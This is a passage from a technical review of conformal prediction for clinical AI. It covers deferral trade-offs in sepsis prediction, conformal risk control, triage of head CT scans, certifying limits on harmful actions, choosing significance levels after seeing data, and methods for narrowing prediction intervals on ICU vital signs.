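The next table gives Yang and colleagues' Boston sepsis counts at four confidence levels, showing the trade-off in moving from one level to the next. A missed death is a patient who died after the system predicted only "survival".

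| Change in confidence | Extra reviews | Errors avoided | Reviews per error avoided | Missed deaths avoided | Reviews per missed death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 90% | 513 | 173 | 3.0 | 32 | 16 |
| 90% to 95% | 844 | 228 | 3.7 | 49 | 17 |
| 95% to 99% | 1,057 | 166 | 6.4 | 27 | 39 |

The eICU patients give nearly the same prices (2.9, 3.7 and 5.6 reviews per error, and 16, 17 and 37 per missed death).

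The rule for choosing α follows directly. Lowering α by one step is worthwhile if

(cost of an error) / (cost of a review) > (extra reviews) / (errors avoided)

A unit that considers one error as bad as five reviews should go from 85% to 95% confidence but no higher, because the next step adds 6.4 reviews for each error it prevents. A unit that considers an error only as bad as two reviews should stay at 85% or try a lower confidence level.

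Going from 90% to 95% confidence turns 844 single answers into undecided cases. Of those answers, 228 (27%) were wrong, so the system leaves about 3.7 more cases undecided for each wrong answer it withdraws. This number rises between 95% and 99% confidence, where only 16% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, because the cutoffs have by then moved to very low and very high predicted risks, where the model is usually right.

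*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the classic version of this comparison, which Chow published in 1957. Chow's rule gives the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. If an error is five times as bad as a review, the threshold is 80%, because a 20% chance of an error is then as bad as one review. The rule needs accurate probabilities for each patient, whereas the conformal version only needs counts from patients with known outcomes.

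Both calculations assume that reviewers are always right. Singh and colleagues also count the reviewer's own error rate against deferring a case, which can reverse the conclusion. If clinicians misjudge 20% of the patients they review, the step from 90% to 95% removes 228 model errors and adds about 169 clinician errors, so avoiding one error takes about 14 reviews instead of 3.7. The step from 95% to 99% removes 166 errors and adds about 211, which makes the combined system worse. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) found a related pattern when it sent uncertain cases to human experts. Accuracy approached that of the best expert as α fell toward 0 and that of the model alone as α rose toward 1. For a range of values in between, the combination was more accurate than either.

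Singh and colleagues also ask whether a system should defer cases at all. They compare it with an ordinary model that answers every case and solve for the review cost at which the two are equally expensive:

break-even review cost = (ordinary model's error cost − conformal system's error cost) / (share of cases deferred)

At 90% confidence, the sepsis system deferred 1,229 patients for review and made 1,011 fewer false predictions of death than the ordinary model from the same study, while both missed the same number of deaths. Deferral beats this model only if a review is less than 0.82 times as burdensome as a false prediction of death. If both just mean that a doctor visits the bedside, the hospital loses nothing by treating every deferred patient as a predicted death.

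### Different levels for deaths and survivors

Missing a death is usually worse than a false alarm, so a single α for both outcomes is rarely the best choice. With calibration by class, a hospital can set them separately. Call the level for patients who die α_D and the level for survivors α_S. Lowering α_D withdraws "survival" answers, and lowering α_S withdraws "death" answers. The Boston counts give a price for each:

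| Change in α | "Survival" answers withdrawn | Missed deaths avoided | Reviews per missed death | "Death" answers withdrawn | False "death" answers avoided | Reviews per false "death" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.10 | 299 | 32 | 9.3 | 214 | 141 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 574 | 49 | 11.7 | 270 | 179 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.01 | 757 | 27 | 28 | 300 | 139 | 2.2 |

At the middle step, avoiding a missed death takes 11.7 reviews instead of 17, because the hospital no longer has to withdraw "death" answers at the same time. A unit that considers a missed death as bad as 20 reviews, and a false "death" answer as bad as one, should set α_D at 0.05 and leave α_S at 0.15 or higher. With α_D at 0.05 and α_S at 0.15, the system would have missed 28 deaths, given 502 false "death" answers and left 1,589 patients undecided. With both levels at 0.05, it would have missed the same 28 deaths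 and given only 182 false "death" answers, but left 2,073 patients undecided.

These estimates of reviews per missed death avoided are rough. The first rests on 32 deaths among 299 withdrawn answers, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 7 to 14 reviews. The estimates may also not hold at another hospital because, as Zwart points out, the two significance levels fix how often the system misses each class but not how many cases it defers. At 95% confidence, the sepsis system had almost the same error rate in Boston and on eICU but deferred a much larger share of the eICU patients.

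### A covered diagnosis and a harmful action

Even a well-chosen α controls only how often the prediction set contains the true diagnosis. The patient's outcome depends on the action that follows, which can be harmful even when the set contains the true diagnosis.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, had two dermatologists assign losses to four actions for each kind of skin lesion. For a melanoma, the losses are 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for an urgent specialist visit. For a common mole, they are 0, 1, 3 and 6. For a patient with a 95% chance of a mole and a 5% chance of melanoma, whose prediction set contains both, routine follow-up has the lowest expected loss, at 0.5, compared with 1.15 for a referral. A clinic that minimizes expected loss would send this patient home, which harms the patient if the lesion is a melanoma,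 even though the prediction set contains the correct diagnosis.

One response is to use a more cautious rule for turning prediction sets into actions. Another is to calibrate on a measure of harm instead of coverage.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage counts a miss by 1 mmHg the same as a miss by 40. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalize split conformal prediction so that the user can choose the *loss*, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. The loss must have a largest possible value B, and it must never increase when the interval or set grows. A limit r on the average loss takes the place of α. The method picks the smallest margin for which

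(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ r

Adding B to the numerator counts the new patient in advance as having the worst possible loss, just as split conformal prediction counts the new patient as a miss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

For the blood-pressure forecasts, the loss can be defined as how far the true pressure falls outside the interval, in mmHg, capped at 10. If the unit accepts an average loss of 1 mmHg, the losses of the 19 calibration patients can add up to at most 10, because the new patient's loss could also be 10 and (10 + 10)/20 = 1. A margin of 15 mmHg meets this limit, since only the two largest errors, 16 and 24, exceed it, with losses of 1 and 9. The patient with a forecast of 72 therefore gets an interval from 57 to 87, close to the 56 to 88 from α = 0.10. If the unit accepts an average loss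 of 2 mmHg, the margin falls to 7.6 and the interval runs from 64.4 to 79.6. This margin would miss 7 of the 19 calibration patients, but four of them by less than 4 mmHg.

The proof resembles the rank argument. Someone who already knew the new patient's loss at every margin could choose the smallest margin for which the average loss over all 20 patients is at most r. The 20 patients are exchangeable and this margin doesn't depend on their order, so the new patient's loss is equally likely to be any of the 20, and its expected value is at most r. The real method assumes the largest possible loss for the new patient, so its margin is at least as wide. A wider margin never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most r.

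If the calibration patients are independent and their losses change smoothly with the margin, the expected loss is also at least r − 2B/(n+1). With 1,000 patients and B = 10 mmHg, the expected loss is at most 0.02 mmHg below r. With 19 patients it can be as much as 1 mmHg below r, so a small calibration set can make the intervals much wider than the limit requires.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, where a model marks the pixels that belong to the polyp. The loss was the share of polyp pixels left unmarked, with a limit of 10% on its average. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. An average of 10% could mean that the model marks nine polyps completely and misses the tenth. A clinic that fears missing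 whole polyps should define the loss as missing a whole polyp.

The radiograph study that reported results at 0.45 used conformal risk control with the share of missed findings as its loss. Its limit therefore allows the system to miss up to 45% of findings on average. Clinicians in that design review only the findings the system marks as present, so nobody would catch the misses.

The loss must never increase as sets grow, which rules out the most natural choice, the total cost of errors and reviews. Larger sets cause fewer errors but more reviews, so this total can fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount up to B. They suggest replacing each patient's loss with the worst loss at that margin or any larger one. This doesn't help much with review costs, because at the largest margin every case is undecided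 and needs a review, so the adjusted loss can never fall below the cost of one review per patient.

Two 2026 papers extend the method to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that removing one patient from the data barely changes the chosen threshold. Losses that never increase are a perfectly stable special case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares ways of removing the increases in these losses. One method adjusts the average loss curve instead of each patient's loss, which keeps the curve lower but drops the correction for the new patient. For most hospitals, it is simpler to set a limit on one serious harm with conformal risk control and compare the review costs separately.

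### Conformal triage

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, skip prediction sets and calibrate directly for how often a "high risk" or "low risk" label is right. Their method sorts patients into high risk, low risk and uncertain:

1. Collect recent cases with known outcomes from the hospital that will use the system.
2. For each possible upper cutoff on the predicted risk, count how many patients above it did not have the condition, and compute an upper confidence limit for that error rate.
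3. Use the lowest cutoff at which this limit, and the limit at every higher cutoff, is within the permitted error rate. Patients above it are high risk.
4. Choose the lower cutoff for low-risk patients in the same way.

The guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibrated system, not just on average over calibration sets. It has separate parts for the share of high-risk labels that are correct (the *positive predictive value*) and the share of low-risk labels that are correct (the *negative predictive value*).

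The paper's formulas limit the share of answered patients without the condition who get a high-risk label, not the share of high-risk labels that are wrong. In the sepsis data at 90% confidence, the first share was 14.5%, although nearly half of the "death" answers were wrong. The calibration step divides by the number of patients above the cutoff, which is correct for predictive values, so anyone implementing the method should follow that step rather than the formulas.

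The researchers applied the method to a model that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. From a collection of 9,122 scans labeled from radiology reports, they used 3,000 for calibration and the rest for testing. They also tested on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labeled. In the main comparison, an ordinary cutoff with a negative predictive value of 95% gave 233 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 55%. Conformal triage gave 8 false alarms and no answer for 14% of scans.

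The text attributes the 14% unanswered share to targets of 90% for high-risk labels and 95% for low-risk ones. But in the detailed results, those targets leave 4.8% unanswered on the large collection and 8.2% on the carefully labeled scans, and the share reaches 13.9% only when both targets are 95%. A hospital can expect the share to vary this much with the targets, the data and how the model's outputs are combined.

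The low-risk guarantee failed on the carefully labeled scans, where only 89.3% of the same model version's low-risk labels were right, against a target of 95%. The researchers explain that the radiology reports had missed some abnormalities, so the calibration data contained too few positive cases. The method guarantees agreement only with the kind of labels used to calibrate it.

### How much evidence a low harm limit needs

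Li and Yu combine prediction sets, actions and a limit on harm. They define a *severe-action error* as a harmful action for a patient with a severe condition, such as taking no action when the patient's chest radiograph shows COVID-19. They start from an earlier method that picks each set and action together by weighing the action's worst-case loss against the probability that the set contains the truth. They add a penalty for any set that leads to a harmful action, in proportion to the predicted probability of a severe condition.

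The resulting policies are then tested in three stages. One part of the calibration data is used to build a list of candidate policies, another to check coverage, and the last to check severe-action errors. A policy is certified only if it passes both checks after a correction for the number of candidates.

On COVID-19 radiographs, the penalty cut severe-action errors from 4.68% to 0.54%, averaged over ten random divisions of the calibration data. The average cost of the actions per patient, using the clinicians' cost table, rose from 0.391 to 1.181, and the average prediction set grew from 1.02 to 1.73 labels out of a possible four. Choosing the safest action for everyone would have removed all severe-action errors at a cost of 2.935.

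Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the added cost per harmful action avoided, which Li and Yu don't calculate. About half of the patients had a severe condition, so the penalty prevented roughly 2.1 harmful actions per 100 patients and added 79 cost units. That is about 37 units per action avoided, on top of the 9 or 10 that the cost table already assigns to each one. A hospital that accepts the trade is judging that its cost table sets the cost of these errors too low. The policies also depend on the costs. When Li and Yu halved the cost of harmful actions, the error rate rose to 3.05% and no candidate met the 1% limit, even before any allowance for chance.

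With the penalty, the observed error rate on COVID-19 radiographs was well below 1%, yet Li and Yu could not certify a 1% limit there or in either of their other two settings, skin lesions and diabetic eye disease. At 5%, they certified the policies for COVID-19 and skin lesions as a whole, but refused the separate claim for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The system had made no errors on its 42 cases. The reason is that zero errors can happen by luck. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the upper limit on p for a test with false-positive rate η is

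1 − η^(1/n)

With the correction for many candidate policies, η is about 0.000037 and the upper limit on the error rate is 21.6%. Without any correction, at η = 0.05, the limit is still 6.9%. A hospital that tests one policy and sees no errors needs 59 severe cases to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify at most 1%.

| Setting | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 5% |
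|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 radiographs | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

Li and Yu calculate these numbers for their full lists of candidates, assuming no errors. The COVID-19 list had 2,394 policies. Cutting it to one before testing lowers the requirement at 1% to 459 cases, still more than they had.

The 1% limit is a convention. Li and Yu took it from research on how much risk emergency doctors accept when they send home patients with chest pain, and five clinicians endorsed it as a reference point.

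### Choosing α after seeing the data

A hospital that sees the interval width at each significance level may be tempted to try several levels and keep the best one. In the typical case described by Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, an analyst computes 95% prediction sets for a yes-or-no outcome, sees that most contain both answers, and switches to 80%. The coverage guarantee then no longer applies, because it requires choosing α without using the calibration data.

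The blood-pressure example shows how far coverage can fall when a team chooses the significance level after seeing the interval width. Suppose the team has 19 calibration patients and will claim 95% confidence only if the interval is at most 30 mmHg wide, and will otherwise use a lower confidence level. Suppose also that, unknown to the team, 90% of future errors are below 15 mmHg. At α = 0.05 the interval's half-width is the largest of the 19 calibration errors, so the team claims 95% only when all 19 are below 15 mmHg. This happens in 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of calibration sets. In those sets coverage averages 0.9 × 19/20, or 85.5%, and never exceeds 90%, so the 95% claim is always false.

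The simplest remedy is to choose α on a separate group of tuning patients who are not used in the final calibration. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) divides the data in two. The decision-maker sees the trade-off curve from one part, picks a level, and then gets fresh estimates of the error rate and cost at that level from the other. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla sketch a similar split, but in their version the analyst judges the width of sets built from the final calibration data. In the example above, the width depends only on those data, so the problem would remain. A hospital should therefore run a trial calibration on the tuning patients alone, use it to choose α, and then compute the final threshold on patients not used for tuning.

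Zwart adds a final audit. After fixing the thresholds, the hospital runs the system on an independent sample and counts the undecided cases and wrong answers, using measures it chose beforehand. If 88 of 300 audit patients are undecided, the true share is very likely between 24% and 35%. When no patients are left for an audit, Zwart recalibrates repeatedly, leaving out one patient each time, but uses the results only for planning.

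Hospitals with too few patients to divide can use bounds that hold for every α at once. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's simplest version picks the threshold that covers a share of at least

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the n calibration patients. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage then reaches 1 − α at every level, so the analyst may choose freely. If the hospital has listed a few levels in advance, it can instead divide δ by their number and apply Zwart's corrected rank to each. With 1,000 calibration patients, a target of 90% and δ = 0.10, the ranks are:

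| What the hospital may choose | Rank of the threshold among 1,000 scores |
|---|---|
| α fixed, 90% coverage on average over calibration sets | 901 |
| α fixed, 90% chance that coverage reaches the target | 913 |
| Any of four levels listed in advance | 919 |
| Any level at all | 939 |

Allowing any significance level to be chosen after seeing the data makes the interval about 14% wider than the ordinary one when errors are Gaussian. With only 200 patients, this rule needs the score that covers 98.7% of them, which makes the interval much wider. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also give a more complicated bound that is tighter at high confidence levels.

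A newer group of methods lets the user choose α separately for each patient, even after seeing the set. They replace p-values with *e-values*, numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, use the score of a candidate outcome divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the candidate's own. The set contains every outcome whose e-value is below 1/α. Whenever the set misses the true outcome, the e-value of that outcome is at least 1/α, however the user picked α. Therefore

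average of (1/α for a miss, 0 otherwise) ≤ 1

Each miss is weighted by 1/α, so a miss at a claimed α of 0.01 counts 100 times and one at 0.20 counts 5 times. Frequent misses at a very small α would therefore break the bound. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) defines validity this way for statistical tests in general. If α doesn't vary much between patients, the bound implies that the miss rate is at most about the average α.

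This freedom can make the intervals much wider. The 19 calibration errors add up to 133.7 mmHg. At α = 0.10 the e-value method gives a margin of 134 mmHg, compared with 16 for the ordinary method, and at 0.20 it gives 45 compared with 11. A larger calibration set would reduce the e-value margin only to about 70 mmHg at α = 0.10, because the margin approaches the average error divided by α. Other e-values may give narrower intervals, but a hospital forecasting blood pressure has little reason to accept the extra width when it could set α once from a tuning sample.

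The approach makes more sense for lists of possible diagnoses. Gauthier and colleagues let a doctor limit the list to, for example, three diseases, and compute the smallest α that keeps each patient's list within that limit. They estimate the average α from the calibration patients, and the doctor can refuse to rely on the lists if the implied coverage is too low. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a model to pick α for each case, aiming for small sets at a low error rate. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to patients who differ from the calibration patients, provided the hospital knows how much more or less common each kind of patient has become.

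## Narrowing intervals while keeping coverage

At a given significance level, a team can narrow its conformal intervals by improving the forecasting model or the nonconformity score. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the team makes these changes without using the calibration patients' data.

### A better forecaster

With the absolute error as the score, a model that makes every error a tenth smaller also makes every interval a tenth narrower.

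A better forecasting model can narrow intervals much more on some datasets than on others. Wang and colleagues tested several models on two sets of intensive care records. On minute-by-minute data, the mean squared errors ranged only from 0.096 to 0.103 (in standardized units). Interval width grows roughly with the square root of that error, so the worst model's intervals would be about 3% wider than the best one's. On hourly data, the errors ranged from 0.0023 to 0.0053, so the worst model's intervals would be about 50% wider.

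### Dividing errors by their expected size

A constant width ignores the fact that some patients are harder to forecast than others. A *normalized* score divides each error by u(x), an estimate of how large the error is likely to be for a patient with features x:

score = |y − ŷ| / u(x)

If q is the conformal threshold for these scores, the interval is

ŷ ± u(x) · q

The estimate u(x) can come from a second model that learns, on the training patients, how large the first model's errors tend to be. The rank argument still holds because the team fixes u(x), like the rest of the score, before calibration. Only the ratios of u(x) between patients affect the intervals. If u(x) were ten times too large for everyone, q would be ten times smaller and the intervals would stay the same.

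Take the earlier example of an ICU where 90% of patients are stable, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, and 10% are deteriorating, with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. With plenty of calibration patients and α = 0.10, the two scores give:

| | Stable patients | Deteriorating patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score: width (mmHg) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Constant score: coverage | 96% | 39% | 90% |
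| Normalized score: width (mmHg) | 16 | 66 | 21 |
| Normalized score: coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both methods cover 90% of patients overall, but the constant interval is too wide for the stable patients and far too narrow for the others. A stable patient with a forecast of 74 mmHg gets a constant interval of 64 to 84, which includes pressures below 65. The normalized interval, 66 to 82, excludes them. A deteriorating patient with a forecast of 76 gets a constant interval of 66 to 86, which looks safe, although the chance of a pressure below 65 is 29%. The normalized interval, 43 to 109, is too wide to guide treatment, but it shows the clinician that the forecast is unreliable.

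At α = 0.10, the normalized intervals are slightly wider on average than the constant-width ones. At 0.05 they average 25 mmHg, compared with 29 for the constant-width intervals, and at 0.01 they average 33, compared with 66, because the deteriorating patients no longer determine the width of every patient's interval.

These figures assume u(x) is exactly right. If it identifies only half of the deteriorating patients and gives the rest the same value as stable patients, overall coverage is still 90%. But the unidentified patients get intervals of ±9 mmHg that contain the true pressure only 35% of the time, compared with 39% with the constant width.

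Difficulty estimates are imperfect in practice. The best one Wang and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual error one minute ahead and 0.37 three minutes ahead. On hourly data, the correlation was 0.28 one hour ahead and 0.23 three hours ahead. Another estimate had almost no correlation with the error beyond the first minute.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Another way to vary interval width between patients is to have the model forecast a low and a high percentile of the outcome, L(x) and U(x), instead of a single value. When the model is trained to forecast the 5th percentile, each mmHg the forecast is too high adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each mmHg it is too low adds 0.05. The average penalty is smallest when 5% of outcomes fall below the forecast.

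These percentile forecasts carry no coverage guarantee. Wang and colleagues point this out about two earlier ICU studies that used them for vital signs, including the one by He and Chiang. *Conformalized quantile regression* adds the guarantee with the score

score = max(L(x) − y, y − U(x))

and the interval

L(x) − q to U(x) + q

The score is positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. If the model forecasts a range of 64 to 81 mmHg, a measured pressure of 60 scores 4 and one of 70 scores −6. A threshold of 3 widens the interval to 61–84 mmHg. If the model's ranges were too wide, the threshold is negative and the interval shrinks.

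The range can be asymmetric around the most likely value, which suits a patient whose pressure is more likely to fall than to rise. But the calibration step adds the same margin for everyone, so the range is wider for patients who are harder to predict only if the percentile model makes it wider.

The wearable study *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* trained a model on seven features of the heart's electrical signal and the pulse at the wrist, using data from 483 people. The model estimated the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of blood pressure, so its starting range aimed at 90% coverage even when the target was 95%. This helps explain why the margin grew so much when α was lowered from 0.10 to 0.05. Training the model on the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as well would have let it give more of the extra width to people whose pressure is hard to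 estimate, although the 95% interval might then fail to contain the 90% one.

A better score could not have made these intervals usefully narrow, however, because the forecasts were only slightly better than guessing the average pressure for everyone. For diastolic pressure (the pressure between heartbeats), the average daytime error was 9.5 mmHg. Guessing the average would have given an error of about 11.5 mmHg if the pressures followed a bell curve.

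### Separate margins above and below

A model's forecasts can be consistently too high or too low. If they are 6 mmHg too high on average, with a scatter of 5 mmHg around that average, the usual score gives a 90% interval of about ±12.4 mmHg. A forecast of 72 mmHg then has an interval from about 60 to 84 mmHg, although the true pressure is most likely near 66 mmHg.

Calibrating each end of the interval separately fixes this. The team ranks the values of ŷ − y to set the lower margin and the values of y − ŷ to set the upper one, each at level α/2. In the example, the interval narrows from 25 mmHg to 16 mmHg, running from 58 to 74. The chance of a miss on each side is at most α/2, so the total is at most α.

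Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias*, prove that a constant bias b can widen symmetric intervals by up to 2|b| but does not change the width of asymmetric intervals. Their proof covers the absolute-error score and conformalized quantile regression, but not normalized scores.

A hospital can also set different error rates for the two sides of the interval. If an unexpectedly low pressure is more dangerous than a high one, the hospital could allow 2% of pressures to fall below the interval and 8% above it.

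Separate margins need more calibration patients, because each side uses only part of α. Finite margins at α/2 require n ≥ 2/α − 1, which is 19 patients at α = 0.10 and 39 at α = 0.05. Cheung and colleagues measured organ volumes and radiation doses on CT scans reconstructed from fewer X-ray images than usual. They had only 19 calibration patients and used α = 0.15, so each margin had to be the most extreme of the 19 errors.

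The reconstructions overestimated the volume of the right lung by about 66 cm³, and separate margins shortened its intervals by 109 cm³ on average. Separate margins also shortened the intervals for three of the other seven measures but lengthened them for the remaining four. The interval for the maximum dose to the heart grew by 334 Gy, several times the dose of a whole course of radiotherapy.

With so few patients, it may be better to estimate the bias, subtract it from the forecasts and keep the symmetric score. Cheung and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the correction by minimizing the interval length on the calibration set. To keep the coverage guarantee, a hospital should run it on patients outside that set, since the correction is part of the model. If the bias appears after calibration, as when a pressure sensor starts to drift, neither approach helps unless the hospital recalibrates.

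### Reusing data instead of splitting it

A hospital with only 100 patients loses a lot by setting half aside. *Cross-conformal* methods let every patient serve for both training and calibration. One version, called CV+, works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into ten groups, keeping all records of one patient together.
2. Train ten models, each on nine of the groups.
3. Compute each patient's error, R, using the model that did not train on that patient.
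4. For a new patient, take each of the 100 earlier patients in turn. Let the model that did not train on that earlier patient make a forecast, then subtract R for a low value and add R for a high value.
5. At α = 0.10, the interval runs from the 10th smallest low value to the 91st smallest high value.

Each model trains on 90 patients instead of 50, and the margins are based on 100 errors instead of 50. But because the errors come from different models, the rank argument no longer applies directly, and the proven coverage is only about 1 − 2α, or 80% here. In practice, coverage is usually close to 90%. The *jackknife+* is the same method with one patient in each group, and its guarantee is exactly 1 − 2α.

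A simpler method collects the errors in the same way but centers the interval on the prediction of one final model trained on all patients. This method has no general coverage guarantee, because the final model can behave differently from the ten models that produced the errors. A hospital with thousands of patients gains little from any of these methods and is better off splitting its data.

### An experiment on vital signs

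Wang and colleagues tried to improve on normalized scores by describing each patient's difficulty with several numbers instead of one. They trained a second network to reconstruct the patient's recent vital signs from the forecasting model's internal representation of them. Large reconstruction errors suggest that the patient is unlike the training patients. A normalized score has to add these errors into a single u(x), which can hide a spike in one signal, such as heart rate. Their two new methods keep one reconstruction error per input:

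- The *nearest-neighbor* method finds the calibration cases whose reconstruction errors are most similar to the new patient's and takes a high-ranked forecast error among them as the margin.
- The *Gaussian copula* method fits a joint distribution to the reconstruction errors and forecast errors, then reads off the margin that should contain 95% of outcomes given the new patient's reconstruction errors.

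They compared these with six normalized conformal intervals at α = 0.05. One used the sum of the reconstruction errors as u(x), and the other five used standard uncertainty estimates, including those from Bayesian neural networks and a Gaussian process. None of the six baselines had a constant width, so the experiment doesn't show how much normalization itself helped.

The minute-level forecasts used data from MIMIC, an older set of ICU monitor recordings, and covered six signals one to three minutes ahead. The hourly forecasts used data from the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 and covered three blood-pressure measures, heart rate and urine output one to three hours ahead.

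| Method | Finite-sample guarantee | Minute-level data | Hourly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized conformal | Yes, if cases are exchangeable | Worse coverage than both new methods | The reconstruction-error version came a close second |
| Nearest neighbors | None proved | Among the two best overall, with slightly wider intervals | Poorer coverage |
| Gaussian copula | None proved | Among the two best overall, with slightly wider intervals | Best overall, with the narrowest intervals |

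The size of these differences is unclear because Wang and colleagues present coverage and width as a heatmap in which each measure runs from the best method to the worst, so a gap of one percentage point could look the same as a gap of twenty. Their overall ranking also depends heavily on coverage. It is based on the sum of the width (as a share of the vital sign's range), the average distance of the misses from the interval, and 1,000 times the squared distance of coverage from 95.1%. Coverage of 94% therefore adds as much to the score as widening every interval by 12% of the vital sign's range.

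The minute-level comparison also rests on few patients. Only 57 had all six signals, with 10% used for calibration and 20% for testing, so the 8,765 calibration cases came from about six people and the 12,032 test cases from about eleven. Minutes from six people are not exchangeable with a minute from a seventh, so even the normalized intervals had no strict coverage guarantee.

Wang and colleagues attribute the split result to sampling rate, calibration set size and the shape of the errors, which were closer to Gaussian in the hourly data. All three differ between the two datasets, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

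The new methods lack a coverage guarantee for different reasons. The nearest-neighbor method uses the conformal rank formula, whose guarantee requires the patient and the calibration group to be interchangeable. They are not, because the method picks a new group around each patient, who is always at its center. The copula method has correct coverage only if the fitted distribution is right.

A hospital that prefers either method can restore the coverage guarantee by using the method's margin as u(x) in a normalized score and computing q on fresh calibration patients.

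### Why shorter intervals can be worse

When two conformal methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is usually considered better. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useless method can win by this rule.

In one example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years", which is right for 60%. Another tells a random three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". The second doctor is also right for 60% (0.75 × 80%), with an average interval of 3.75 years instead of 4. But the second doctor tells a quarter of patients that they will recover at once, and may give different answers to a patient who asks twice.

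The general construction works with any conformal method. With probability 1 − p, it returns an interval of zero width. Otherwise it returns the ordinary interval at a lower significance level,

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p

Overall coverage is then p(1 − α′) = 1 − α, as before. The average width falls if p can be chosen so that the wider intervals cost less than the empty ones save. Write W(c) for the width at coverage c. For widths that change smoothly, this is possible when

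W(1 − α)/(1 − α) > W′(1 − α)

The left side is the average width per point of coverage so far, and the right side is the width the next point would add.

The condition fails for Gaussian errors centered on zero. It can hold when forecasts are badly biased, because even low coverage then needs a wide interval, and widening it by a few more mmHg adds a lot of coverage. For Gaussian errors with a constant bias and α = 0.10, the condition holds only if the bias is at least 3.8 times the scatter. A blood-pressure model with a scatter of 5 mmHg would need a bias of about 19 mmHg, which a team should notice.

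In their experiments, Min and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the outcomes. This shortened the average interval on nine of ten datasets, by at most 5%. The result is therefore a reason for caution when using average interval length as a measure, but the problem is unlikely to arise in a hospital system.

A more realistic risk comes from randomness in training. If a team retrains the network behind u(x) many times and keeps the run with the narrowest intervals, the improvement may be due to luck. Min and colleagues propose measuring *interval stability*, the variance of a patient's interval width when the same method is rerun on the same calibration data. It is zero for constant-width intervals and was above zero on all ten datasets for normalized intervals with a retrained u(x). The measure detects only randomness, so a system that gave zero-width intervals to every patient whose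 record number ended in 7 would still have perfect stability.

Average width can also mislead even when no trick is used to shrink it. In the table of stable and deteriorating patients, the constant score has the smaller average width, 20 mmHg against 21, but covers only 39% of the patients in most danger.

No method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case, so Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, estimated how far each method's local coverage is from the target on general, non-clinical data. They trained a classifier to predict, from the features, whether an interval would contain the outcome. If coverage were 90% everywhere, no classifier could beat a constant prediction of 90%. The amount by which the classifier beats that constant prediction gives an estimate, usually on the low side, of the average distance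 between local coverage and the target.

The next table gives the average width (in each dataset's own units) and this distance in percentage points for their six single-outcome datasets. The last column shows whichever of the 13 methods had the narrowest intervals.

| Dataset | Constant width | Normalized | Narrowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 1.39, off by 4.6 | 1.35, off by 1.8 | 1.21, off by 4.9 |
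| bank8FM | 0.81, off by 9.8 | 0.91, off by 1.4 | 0.71, off by 5.9 |
| cpu_act | 1.14, off by 9.6 | 1.13, off by 3.7 | 0.97, off by 3.9 |
| house_8L | 1.63, off by 5.8 | 1.62, off by 2.2 | 1.35, off by 4.0 |
| miami | 0.98, off by 8.4 | 0.87, off by 3.3 | 0.87, off by 3.3 |
| sulfur | 1.49, off by 5.3 | 1.43, off by 4.7 | 1.36, off by 4.7 |

Normalizing the score brought local coverage closer to 90% on all six datasets and narrowed the intervals on five, though sometimes only slightly. On the sixth, bank8FM, normalization widened the intervals by 12% on average, but local coverage strayed from the target by only a seventh as much as without it. A team that judged by average width would have rejected the normalized score there. Choosing the method with the narrowest intervals gave clearly worse local coverage than normalization on three datasets and made little or no difference on the other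 three.

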